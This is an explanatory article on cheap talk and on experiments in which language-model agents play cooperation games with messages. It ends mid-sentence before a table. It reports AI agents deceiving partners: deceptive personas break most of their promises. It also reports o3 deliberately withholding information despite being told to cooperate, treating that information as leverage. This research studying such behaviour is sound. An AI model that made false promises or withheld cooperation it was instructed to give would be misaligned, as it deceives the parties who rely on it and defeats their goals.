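# Cheap talk and cooperation in experiments with language-model players

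## What is cheap talk, and when should it change what players do?

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that neither binds the players nor directly affects their payoffs. Two colleagues who agree by phone where to have dinner are using cheap talk, because either can still drive to a different restaurant without breaking a contract or losing a deposit. Economists have modelled cheap talk since the early 1980s. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups studied it in language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers had models play games in which private gain can conflict with the common good, let them send messages, and counted how often they cooperated.

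Cheap talk consists of messages that do not directly affect payoffs. It can still change what everybody earns, because a listener who believes a message may act differently. The size of this effect depends on the game. In *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the theory, Farrell and Rabin (1996) rejected two extreme views that economists had tended to hold, that such talk should not be believed and that players who can talk will reach a good outcome.

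### The games

In the two-player games, Ann and Ben each choose between two actions without first seeing the other's choice, and a table lists the points each player gets for every pair of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, the actions are to cooperate or defect. Ann's points come first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

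Each payoff has a letter: R (reward) for joint cooperation, P (punishment) for joint defection, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector. Any two-player game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns Ann more whatever Ben does (5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if he defects), and the same holds for Ben. So if both players maximize their own points, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. Joint defection is the game's only equilibrium, which is a set of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

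The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here R > T > P > S, so Ann does best to hunt whatever Ben hunts. The game has two equilibria, joint stag and joint hare. Both players prefer joint stag, but each risks getting nothing by hunting stag, because the other may hunt hare.

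*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026; LLM stands for large language model) uses four games, made by assigning the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 to the four payoffs in different orders. Two are the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The other two are snowdrift (T > R > S > P), in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the partner, and harmony (R > S > T > P), in which cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does.

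Public goods games extend the same conflict to larger groups. Members put tokens into a pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and everyone gets an equal share. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, gave each of four players 20 tokens and multiplied the pot by 1.6, so each token given returned only 0.4 tokens to its giver. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four give everything and 20 if nobody gives. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others end with 24 each.

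With a common resource the players take from a shared stock instead of paying into one. In the version that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, used, each player catches between 0 and 5 fish, and the lake collapses if the total catch passes a threshold. Their other group games are a public goods game and four more:

- the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits the bill equally and each member is tempted to order the expensive dish;
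- the volunteer's dilemma, in which someone must bear a cost or all suffer a large loss;
- the El Farol bar, where an evening out is fun only if fewer than half of the players go;
- the weakest link, in which effort is costly and the reward equals the lowest effort anyone makes.

### The standard experiment

In these studies, an agent is a language model with its instructions and its record of past rounds. In the prompts Madmoun and Lahlou published for a four-player stag hunt, the model first reads which player it is, that its sole objective is to maximise its own score, the payoffs, and what everyone said and did in earlier rounds. It then reasons in writing and picks a single word to broadcast, which the instructions describe as non-binding cheap talk. Once all four players have chosen a word, a second prompt shows the words to everyone, repeats the payoffs and asks whether the words signal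 an intent to cooperate or might be a trick. The model reasons again and names its action, and the program scores the round. In the baseline, which has no messages, the agents see only the rules and the history before choosing an action.

A plan for such a round has three parts: what to say, what to do if the partner signals cooperation, and what to do if the partner does not. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists all eight possible plans. It simulates simple programmed players, not language models. One plan is to signal cooperation and then cooperate only with partners who also signal it. Another is to signal cooperation and always defect. Four of the eight plans ignore the partner's signal. The cooperation rate alone does not distinguish these plans, so several studies also compare each announcement (an agent's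 public statement of what it will do next) with the action that followed. A promise is an announcement to other players that one will cooperate.

### A promise in a single prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma once, and Ben promises to cooperate. Let p be the probability Ann assigns to Ben cooperating after she reads his message. On average, she earns 3p if she cooperates and 5p + 1(1 − p), or 4p + 1, if she defects. Defecting earns her p + 1 more points, so Ben's message can change p but can't make cooperation her better choice. Believing the promise even increases her gain from defecting, from 1.1 points when p is 0.1 to 1.9 points when p is 0.9.

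She also learns nothing from the promise about what Ben plans to do, because he benefits from her cooperation either way. He gains 3 points from it if he cooperates too (3 rather than 0) and 4 if he defects (5 rather than 1).

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of messages. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what it says. If two colleagues want to eat dinner together and don't care where, "I'm going to the Italian place" has both properties. A promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has neither.

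All of this assumes that players care only about points. Farrell and Rabin noted that people in experiments often behave as if they preferred to return cooperation, which makes the dilemma more like a stag hunt. Madmoun and Lahlou tell their agents that only the score counts, as do Lorè and colleagues, but the models may still act on habits picked up from human writing.

### A promise in the stag hunt

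Let p be the probability that Ben hunts stag. On average, hunting stag earns Ann 4p points, and hunting hare earns her 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p + 2. Stag pays more when 4p > p + 2, that is, when p is above 2/3. If Ann knows nothing about Ben and puts p at 1/2, she should hunt hare. If he says "stag" and she then puts p at 0.9, hunting stag earns her 3.6 points on average and hunting hare earns her 2.9, so his message has changed her best choice without changing the payoffs.

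How much a message must change a player's expectations depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt of Lorè and colleagues (5 for joint stag, 0 for stag alone, 3 for hare against stag, 1 for joint hare), stag is the better choice if the chance that the other player hunts it exceeds 1/3. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal should therefore hunt stag even without a message. In Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player version, a stag hunter gets 10 points if all four hunt stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare is always worth 3. Stag is the better choice if the chance that all three others hunt it exceeds 0.3. If the three choose independently, each must hunt stag with a probability of about 0.67.

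In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that an agreement to play the better equilibrium conveys no information about what the players will do. Suppose Ben intends to hunt hare. In the table above, he earns 3 if Ann hunts stag and only 2 if she hunts hare, so he would still say "stag" to encourage her to hunt stag. Since Ben would say "stag" whichever he planned to hunt, Ann learns nothing from it and should choose as if he had said nothing. Hunting stag is riskier in Aumann's own example, which pays each player 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. These payoffs raise the threshold to 7/8.

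In Farrell and Rabin's terms, "stag" is self-committing but not self-signaling. They acknowledged the force of the argument but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the two hunters coordinate. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, gave a reason why it might. If Ben says "stag" and expects Ann to believe him, he does best by hunting stag, which earns him 4 points instead of 3, so sending the message can lead him to do what he said.

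Charness also considered Farrell's remark that Aumann's criticism is compelling if Ben chooses his move before his message, but that it is an open question whether it holds if he speaks first and decides afterwards. People in Charness's experiment behaved much as this distinction suggests. However, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton found that human agreements were fragile in games with Aumann's payoff structure.

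Aumann's objection applies only when a hare hunter profits from others hunting stag. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, a hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, so an agent that plans to hunt hare gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. High cooperation after a one-word message in that game is therefore weak evidence against Aumann. The same result would be stronger evidence with the payoffs used by Lorè and colleagues, where a hare hunter earns 3 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter.

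### When everyone ignores the messages

The classic model of cheap talk, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), concerns facts rather than intentions. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that determines both players' payoffs. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several ranges the fact lies in.

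Farrell and Rabin's illustration is a job applicant with ability t who would like the employer to believe t + b, a little more than the truth. Suppose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the applicant can say only "low" or "high", and the employer then assumes the average ability of those who say that word. An applicant on the dividing line between "low" and "high" must find the two words equally good, which puts the line at 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and the employer believes 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An applicant of ability 0.2 would like the employer to believe 0.3. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the applicant truthfully says "low". Once b reaches 0.25, the line would fall at or below 0, so the applicant's words convey nothing.

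Whatever the players' interests, there is always also an equilibrium in which messages mean nothing, which game theorists call babbling. If Ann ignores what Ben says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if his words are unrelated to his plans, she is right to ignore them. In the stag hunt, both can send arbitrary messages and hunt hare, and neither gains by being the only one to listen or to speak clearly. Farrell and Rabin thought this an absurd prediction for people with a common language, who start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But the payoffs don't rule it out. The theory allows for talk to bring everyone to the stag or to do nothing, so its effect on a given group of agents has to be measured by comparison with the baseline.

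### What repetition changes

Players who will meet again can punish each other. Suppose that after every round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a chance d of another, and that Ann and Ben both follow a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect in every later round. If Ann keeps cooperating, she can expect R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If she defects now, she gets T once and P from then on, T + dP/(1 − d) in all. She has no reason to defect as long as

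R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the payoffs above this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At exactly 0.5 both courses are worth 6 points. At 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14.

Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so talk can affect which equilibrium the players choose. With d = 0.75, the expected totals over the whole game are as follows:

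| | Ben retaliates | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann retaliates** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Ann always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt between two ways of playing the prisoner's dilemma. Ann should start by cooperating if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that Ben also follows the retaliation rule, and a believable message could raise her estimate above that threshold. But Aumann's objection applies again, because if Ben plans to defect throughout, he earns 8 instead of 4 when Ann starts by cooperating. Farrell and Rabin made the same point about two firms that discuss cutting their output, since each wants the other to cut regardless of its own plans. They added that an invitation to cut output would become self-signaling if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never cooperated.

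In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round removes the threat of later punishment. Both players defect in that round whatever has happened before, so cooperating in the round before it earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The repeated stag hunt doesn't have this problem, because both players choosing stag is an equilibrium even in the last round.

### How the experiments differ

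Researchers have varied the standard protocol in ways that bear on these arguments, including the form of the message. Madmoun and Lahlou allow one word, as does *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), which uses the same four-player stag hunt. Lorè and colleagues ask for one sentence of about eight or nine words and forbid agents to disclose their action in it. Agents that obey can express goodwill, but they announce nothing that they could later keep or break. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, let agents write freely. An agent can then explain itself or set conditions, and the researchers have to sort the messages into types before they can identify the promises.

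Studies also differ in when agents send messages. Lorè and colleagues hold back the first agent's message until the second agent has written its own, so neither can reply to the other before acting. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents make announcements in a fixed order, so the last one sees the other four before making its own. Tirapongprasert and colleagues have agents send messages after acting, and the partner reads them in later rounds. Their program also flips 10% of the chosen actions at random, so an agent can use a message to apologise for a defection it did not intend, or to pass off a deliberate one as an accident.

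In most of these experiments the agent writes its own message. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues assign the announcement and let the model choose only the action, so that every model has the same opportunities to deviate. This would not happen if some models announced more cautiously than others. However, a broken announcement means less when the agent didn't choose to make it. In *When Agents Lie* the agents choose their announcements, but only after writing down in private what they intend to do and say. This is closer to the order of decisions in which, according to Farrell, Aumann's criticism is compelling.

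With more than two players, the experimenter must also decide who sees whose messages. El Mir and colleagues compared a group in which everyone sees every message with a ring, where each agent sees only its two neighbours' messages, and a star, where one central agent sees every message and the others see only the central agent's. They ran each arrangement with and without telling the agents about the limits on who sees what.

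Finally, the experiments differ in what agents know about when the game ends. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* uses a single round. Madmoun and Lahlou's prompt for a three-round prisoner's dilemma includes the number of rounds remaining, so the argument from the last round applies in full. Lorè and colleagues play ten rounds and Tirapongprasert and colleagues thirty, but neither group tells the agents when play will stop or how likely another round is. Each agent therefore has to guess d, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defection is the better choice from the start if that guess is below 0.5.

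## Do messages help when all players gain by cooperating together?

In a stag hunt, all players prefer the outcome in which everyone cooperates, so messages only have to make each player confident enough that the others will cooperate. Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether a single word can do this. They formed groups of four different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3), shuffled the models' player positions between trials, and had each group play three rounds. The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each player could broadcast one word before acting.

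El Mir and colleagues quote the 96.7% figure in a follow-up that shares an author with the original study, but the abstract in the March 2026 conference proceedings gives 48.3%. The two figures may count the same successes against different totals, since 29 out of 30 is 96.7% and 29 out of 60 is 48.3%. If 48.3% is right, messages still helped a great deal, but cooperation failed about as often as it succeeded.

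"Stag" made up 73% of the agents' messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which Madmoun and Lahlou found less effective because these words don't specify which action to take. "Hunt" could refer to either of the two actions, "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare".

### Why one word can be enough

In this game, a player who hunts stag earns 10 points if all four players do so and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always earns 3. Suppose an agent has no idea what the others will do and gives each of them a 50% chance of hunting stag. The chance that all three do so is 1/8, so hunting stag is worth 1.25 points on average and the agent should hunt hare. If all three then tell the agent they will hunt stag and it raises each chance to 90%, the chance that all three do so becomes 0.9³, or about 0.73. Hunting stag is now worth about 7.3 points on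 average, so the agent should hunt stag.

A longer message would add little, because the group only has to settle on one of two equilibria, all four members prefer the same one, and they have no gains to divide. A player who plans to hunt hare has no reason to lie about it. Since everyone sees all four one-word messages, each agent also knows that the others have read the same promises and have the same reason for confidence.

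In later rounds, players' choices depend on what the others have done as well as what they say. If all four hunt stag in the first round, each has seen the others keep their promise. But if even one hunts hare, the stag hunt fails, and everyone sees that too. When El Mir and colleagues ran the game for five rounds with the same four models, the agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 85% in the last. All four chose stag in 77% of rounds.

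### What a baseline of zero implies

Whether a baseline of exactly 0% means the models had no inclination to cooperate depends on what the rate counts. If it counts rounds in which all four agents hunted stag, agents that each independently chose stag 30% of the time would succeed in fewer than 1% of rounds. If it counts individual choices, every agent hunted hare every time, which is an equilibrium because any agent that switched to stag alone would lose 3 points.

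Either way, the groups started at the lower equilibrium, so the rise to 96.7% mostly reflects the distance between the two equilibria, not how persuasive the word was. Stag becomes the better choice once an agent thinks each of the others has more than about a 67% chance of choosing it, so a word that raised everyone's estimate just past that point could produce the same jump as one that everyone fully believed.

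In other stag hunts, models have cooperated much more often without messages. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of 15 frontier models in high-stakes scenarios, found that models vary widely in how often they pick the cooperative option. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) used the two-player payoffs from Ann and Ben's table and gave each agent a persona, a character written into its instructions. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models from the groups that scored 0%, chose stag more than 81% of the time without messages in pairs with one cooperative and one selfish agent.

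Free conversation then lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate to 37%. In Mistral Large's mixed pairs, the rate fell from about 50% to 27%. Such a fall can happen even when communication works. If the selfish agent reveals in its message that it will hunt hare, the cooperative agent does better to hunt hare too and earn 2 points instead of 0. These payoffs, unlike those in the four-player game, also give a hare hunter a reason to lie.

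### When some promises are false

El Mir and colleagues ran 720 trials of the four-player game, 240 with each of three line-ups. The first line-up was Madmoun and Lahlou's, and the other two brought in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for six model families in all. The trials measure how easily the cooperation breaks down. They can't measure how much messages add, because every condition included them.

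In some trials, a script replaced one or two agents and always broadcast "stag" before hunting hare. Because the script broke these announcements, they are not evidence that models deceive one another. The 0% success rate of these groups does not reflect the models' choices either, since the rules require four stag hunters. The remaining agents could only decide whether to keep trying. The table gives the percentage of them that hunted stag in each round, for the first line-up.

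| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false signaller | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One false signaller | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two false signallers | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One that hunts hare half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

More than half of the agents stopped hunting stag after one betrayal. The rest continued, earning 0 points a round when hunting hare would have earned them 3. The response depended heavily on the model. With one false signaller, Mixtral switched to hare for good after the first betrayal in all 13 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in all 19, but Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13. The two models that always switched earned 2.42 points a round, and the two that usually persisted earned 0.45.

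It is less clear whether the agents that kept cooperating understood what was happening. In the fifth round, one Qwen agent wrote that another player had consistently hunted hare, then suggested that the repeated cooperative words might be a sign of growing trust, and chose stag again. But across all the reasoning that El Mir and colleagues analysed, Qwen and Llama mentioned betrayal in only 16–21% of cases, compared with 88–92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet. The claim that agents detect the betrayal within a round seems to fit the models that stopped cooperating better than those that continued.

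A model's persistence can also vary between groups. In the four-player line-ups, GPT-4o ended up hunting hare for good in all 27 of its trials, and in 12 of them it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. In groups of five and six, it switched to hare for good in only 10 of 27 trials.

Groups could still succeed with the script that hunted hare half the time, and they did in 12% of rounds. With such a partner, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the other two players both hunt stag exceeds 60%, or about 77% each if they choose independently. The agents were already below that by the second round. The script earned 2.64 points a round and the others 2.37, so both did worse than an agent that always hunted hare.

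Much of this fragility comes from the rule that all four must take part. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, had groups of five copies of the same model play a stag hunt in which three stag hunters were enough. They used seven models, among them GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A successful stag hunter got 4 points, an unsuccessful one got 0, and a hare was worth 2. If each of the other four hunts stag with probability q, an agent should join them when the chance that at least two do so is 1/2 or more:

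1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³ ≥ 1/2.

This holds once q reaches about 0.39. If all five had to take part, q would have to be about 0.84.

The agents chose in turn, each reading the earlier choices, while a program secretly reversed some agents' choices. The reversal changed both what the others read and what counted in the game, so these reports were not strictly cheap talk. When the program reversed the choice of one of the five agents, groups succeeded 97% of the time. When it reversed four, they succeeded 12% of the time, but the agents' original choices would have been enough in 78% of cases. The misleading reports therefore discouraged the agents far less than the final success rate suggests.

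### When agents cannot hear everyone

El Mir and colleagues also ran the ring and the star without false signallers. Both limit whose messages each player sees. The table shows how often all four players hunted stag.

| | Everyone sees every word | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told about the arrangement | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents not told | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Cooperation collapsed when the researchers told agents about the limits, but it barely fell when they imposed the same limits without mentioning them. They conclude that the damage comes from reasoning about hidden information, not from losing the information itself.

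The payoffs make this plausible. An agent might think a player who has said "stag" is 90% likely to choose it, and a player it can't hear is 50% likely to. On the edge of the star it hears one player out of three, so stag is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.25 points, and hare is better. In the ring it hears two, so stag is worth 4.05 points, which should be enough. But if it lowers its neighbours' chances to 70% because they can't hear everyone either, the value of stag falls to 2.45. Llama and Qwen still chose stag in the ring 67% and 59% of the time, while Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 chose it 7% and 8% of the time. The models split the same way after betrayal.

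However, the two sets of prompts differed in more than the disclosure. The prompts for informed agents included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompts left out the number of players and the unseen players' past actions, so an agent in the ring that read two friendly words could take them for the words of the whole group. Even when everyone saw every word, the success rate was 70% with one set of prompts and 100% with the other. The experiment shows that missing words do little harm to agents who don't know they are missing, but it can't separate the effect of knowing about the limits from the effect of a prompt that invites doubt.

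### When helping is free

The obvious explanation for the success of one-word messages is that the players share an interest in cooperating, and two further experiments test how much this explains. Madmoun and Lahlou repeated their comparison with three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, in a public goods game with punishment. Cooperation again rose from 0% to 100% with messages. The researchers set the multiplier at 4 for four players, so a player who gave a token got it back in full and also earned each of the other three a token. Without messages, the models failed to cooperate even though they would have lost nothing by giving.

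Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found similar failures in a setting with unlimited communication. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, scattered among the group. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks without limit. Sending was free, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers instructed all agents to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program that requested what it needed, sent what others asked for and submitted at once completed 204 tasks. The researchers used this result as the ceiling for the models' performance, then automated either the requests or the sending to find out where each model fell short.

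| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when a program sent information on its behalf, so it understood the task. Its private reasoning suggests that it withheld information deliberately. About 39% of its notes mentioned withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, and one described a piece of information as a future bargaining chip. Yadav and colleagues found no such notes from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. However, the automation test does not cleanly isolate unwillingness to send, because automatic requests cut o3-mini's output to a third of its normal level, possibly by interfering with other work.

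Like the stag hunters, these agents can talk freely and all earn more if everyone does their part, so a common interest and communication are not enough to ensure cooperation. The difference lies in what an agent gets for its own contribution. A stag hunter who trusts the other three gains 7 points by joining them, while an agent that sends information gains nothing directly. When the researchers paid senders a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, o3's completed tasks rose from 34 to 100. Private reward isn't the whole explanation, because instructions that spelled out the three steps raised o3's output by 83% without changing any payoff, and Gemini-2.5-Pro came close to the maximum without the bonus or the instructions.

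## Do messages raise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma?

Theory predicts that messages will make no difference in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Testing this requires knowing how often models cooperate without messages. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for six models. Five date from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning, counted as two), and the sixth is the older GPT-4o. Each model played every other model and a copy of itself. The prompt told agents to maximise their own points, called the actions A0 and A1, and did not name the game.

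Each player scored 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 3 and the cooperator 0. Cooperating therefore always lowered a player's own score by 1 point and raised the partner's by 2, so the average score equaled 1 plus the cooperation rate.

| Version of the game | Average points | Implied cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 1.097 | 10% |
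| New partner each round, partner's record visible | 1.407 | 41% |
| Same partner each round | 1.770 | 77% |
| Mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 1.833 | 83% |
| Enforceable contract | 1.843 | 84% |

GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the single round and accounts for most of the 10%. The newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned in writing first.

In the repeated version, agents read that another round would follow with a probability of 80%. With these payoffs, cooperation can be in a player's interest once that probability reaches 50%. In the contract version, the agents proposed contracts and voted on them, and the winning contract took effect if both accepted it. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead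 of 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does. Without the transfer, the contract would be an ordinary promise. Tewolde and colleagues left cheap talk out of their comparison because defecting remains the better choice whatever the players say.

In the repeated game, messages could still help players start or resume cooperating. Pairs in *CoopEval* cooperated about 77% of the time without messages, so messages would have added little. However, those pairs never had to deal with accidental moves.

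### Recovering from a defection

Tirapongprasert and colleagues flipped 10% of the chosen actions to simulate accidents. All their agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, and had one of three personas. The neutral persona maximises its own payoff. The benevolent one cares about its opponent's payoff as much as its own and doesn't wish to deceive, but will defend its score against exploitation. The deceptive one cares more about its own payoff and may consider misleading its opponent. The researchers ran 15 games with messages and 15 without for each of the six pairings of personas.

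Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt put the chance of another round at 70% each time, which is high enough to sustain cooperation if nobody makes mistakes. With the random flips, even two agents that always mean to cooperate will see at least one defection in 19% of rounds (1 − 0.9²). If they retaliated permanently after a defection, their cooperation would soon end.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, does better, but an accidental defection disrupts cooperation. If Ann defects by accident, Ben defects in the next round while Ann, copying his earlier cooperation, cooperates. They then swap roles every round, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can leave both defecting.

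In one silent game, two neutral agents cooperated until the sixth round, when one defected to probe the other's strategy. After that, one agent would return to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

In the matching game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17 after a stretch of cooperation. One wrote that it was playing "Defect" that round but hoped they could both cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating afterward. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret the message as a signal that the defections were accidental noise, but in the sentence they quote, the agent admits to defecting and doesn't mention a mistake. The useful part of the message is the proposal to resume cooperation, because two agents willing to cooperate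 still have to return to it in the same round, and a message can settle which round that is.

Across all games, the probability that a neutral agent cooperated after a round in which both players had defected was 0.09 without messages (95% confidence interval 0.05–0.14) and 0.22 with them (0.18–0.27). Even with messages, it usually defected again. If two neutral agents make this choice independently, at least one cooperates after 17% of mutual defections without messages and 39% with them. The average wait until one of them cooperates therefore falls from about six rounds to between two and three.

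The researchers also compared the agents' choices with a library of programmed strategies. Without messages, neutral agents most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat, including one that punishes each defection twice, but with messages they resembled forgiving versions. The deceptive persona stayed close to constant defection in both conditions.

The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in messaging. The silent prompt also stated that agents could not communicate with their opponent in any way, which could itself make an agent expect less cooperation.

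### How much the messages reveal

A partner can safely forgive only if the message reliably predicts what the sender will do next. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured this reliability in two ways.

| Persona | Cooperative promises broken | Information about the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0% | 0.50 bits |
| Neutral | 1.1% | 0.49 bits |
| Deceptive | 84% | 0.02 bits |

The first measure counts a promise as broken if the agent promises cooperation but defects, or passes off a deliberate defection as an accident. The agent chooses its action before writing the message, and the prompt for the message repeats that choice, so a low rate of broken promises mainly shows that the agent reported its decision truthfully. It is weaker evidence that the agent would resist a later temptation to defect.

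The second measure is the mutual information between a message and the sender's action in the next round, or how much the message reduces uncertainty about that action for someone who has already seen the sender's current action. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If an agent were equally likely to cooperate or defect, a message that predicted its choice correctly 89% of the time would carry 0.50 bits, and one that was right 58% of the time would carry 0.02 bits.

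Mutual information measures how well messages predict actions, not whether the messages are honest. An agent that always did the opposite of what it said would score as highly as a truthful one, because its partner could learn to reverse the message. The deceptive persona's messages were uninformative because it promised cooperation at similar rates whether it then defected (89% of those rounds) or cooperated (75%).

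### Which persona gains from talk

Making false promises did not earn players more points in this game. The table shows each persona's average points per round against each opponent when messages were allowed.

| | Against neutral | Against benevolent | Against deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.84 | 1.55 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.63 | 1.45 |

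Tirapongprasert and colleagues fed these payoffs into replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which types that earn more than average become more common. If xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ its average payoff against the current population and f̄ the average for everyone, the share changes at the rate

xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

In a population with equal shares of the three personas, the neutral type earns 1.91, the benevolent type 1.97 and the deceptive type 1.59, against an overall average of 1.82. The neutral and benevolent types therefore grow as a share of the population, and the deceptive type shrinks.

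Because there were few games, the researchers resampled them 2,000 times and recalculated each time where the population would settle. A population of one type is stable if a few newcomers of another type would earn less than the residents and die out. Without messages, the all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the resamples and the all-deceptive one in 26%. With messages, the all-benevolent population was stable in 70%, and the deceptive type disappeared.

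The payoffs suggest that talk does not reward kindness. When a benevolent agent met a neutral one, the benevolent agent earned 2.34 points a round and the neutral agent 1.84. Players earn the same amount whenever they choose the same action, so the gap comes entirely from rounds in which only one defected. The defector finishes such a round 5 points ahead, so the benevolent agent must have been the lone defector more often than the neutral agent, by about 10% of all rounds.

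Two benevolent agents also did worse together than two neutral ones, earning 1.90 points a round instead of 2.33. With the random flips, two agents would average 2.89 points each if both always meant to cooperate and 1.29 if both always meant to defect, so the benevolent pairs scored closer to constant defection. Messages raised the share of rounds in which benevolent agents meant to cooperate from 28% to only 33%.

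The benevolent persona's instruction to defend its score may explain why. With messages, its choices came to resemble Hard Tit for Tat, which defects if the partner defected in any of the last three rounds. This strategy protects an agent against deceivers but also heavily punishes accidental defections. A population that shifted from neutral to benevolent would lose 0.43 points a round, even though the benevolent type does slightly better against each opponent. The choice between the two personas is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, though only by a margin of 0.01 points.

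Selection can also favour cooperation without talk. When Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to their silent repeated games, the average score rose from 1.770 to 1.977, close to the maximum of 2. The advantage of cooperators over deceivers also depends on whether they can withhold cooperation from a particular partner, and in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' public goods game, messages helped the deceptive persona instead.

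### The same personas in different models

Models other than Gemma-3-12B respond to talk in different ways. Buscemi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 either a cooperative or a selfish persona and paired each model with a copy of itself. They ran 50 one-shot games for each pairing and condition, and 20 games of ten rounds. The prompt described two people under arrest and presented the payoffs as penalties: 1 each if both cooperated, 3 each if both defected, and, if only one defected, 0 for the defector and 5 for the cooperator.

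In the natural-language condition, one agent wrote a message, the other replied, and both read the exchange before acting. Pairs of cooperative agents cooperated at least 98% of the time in one-shot games with language, so the selfish pairs are more informative. The table shows how often agents in selfish pairs cooperated in one-shot games.
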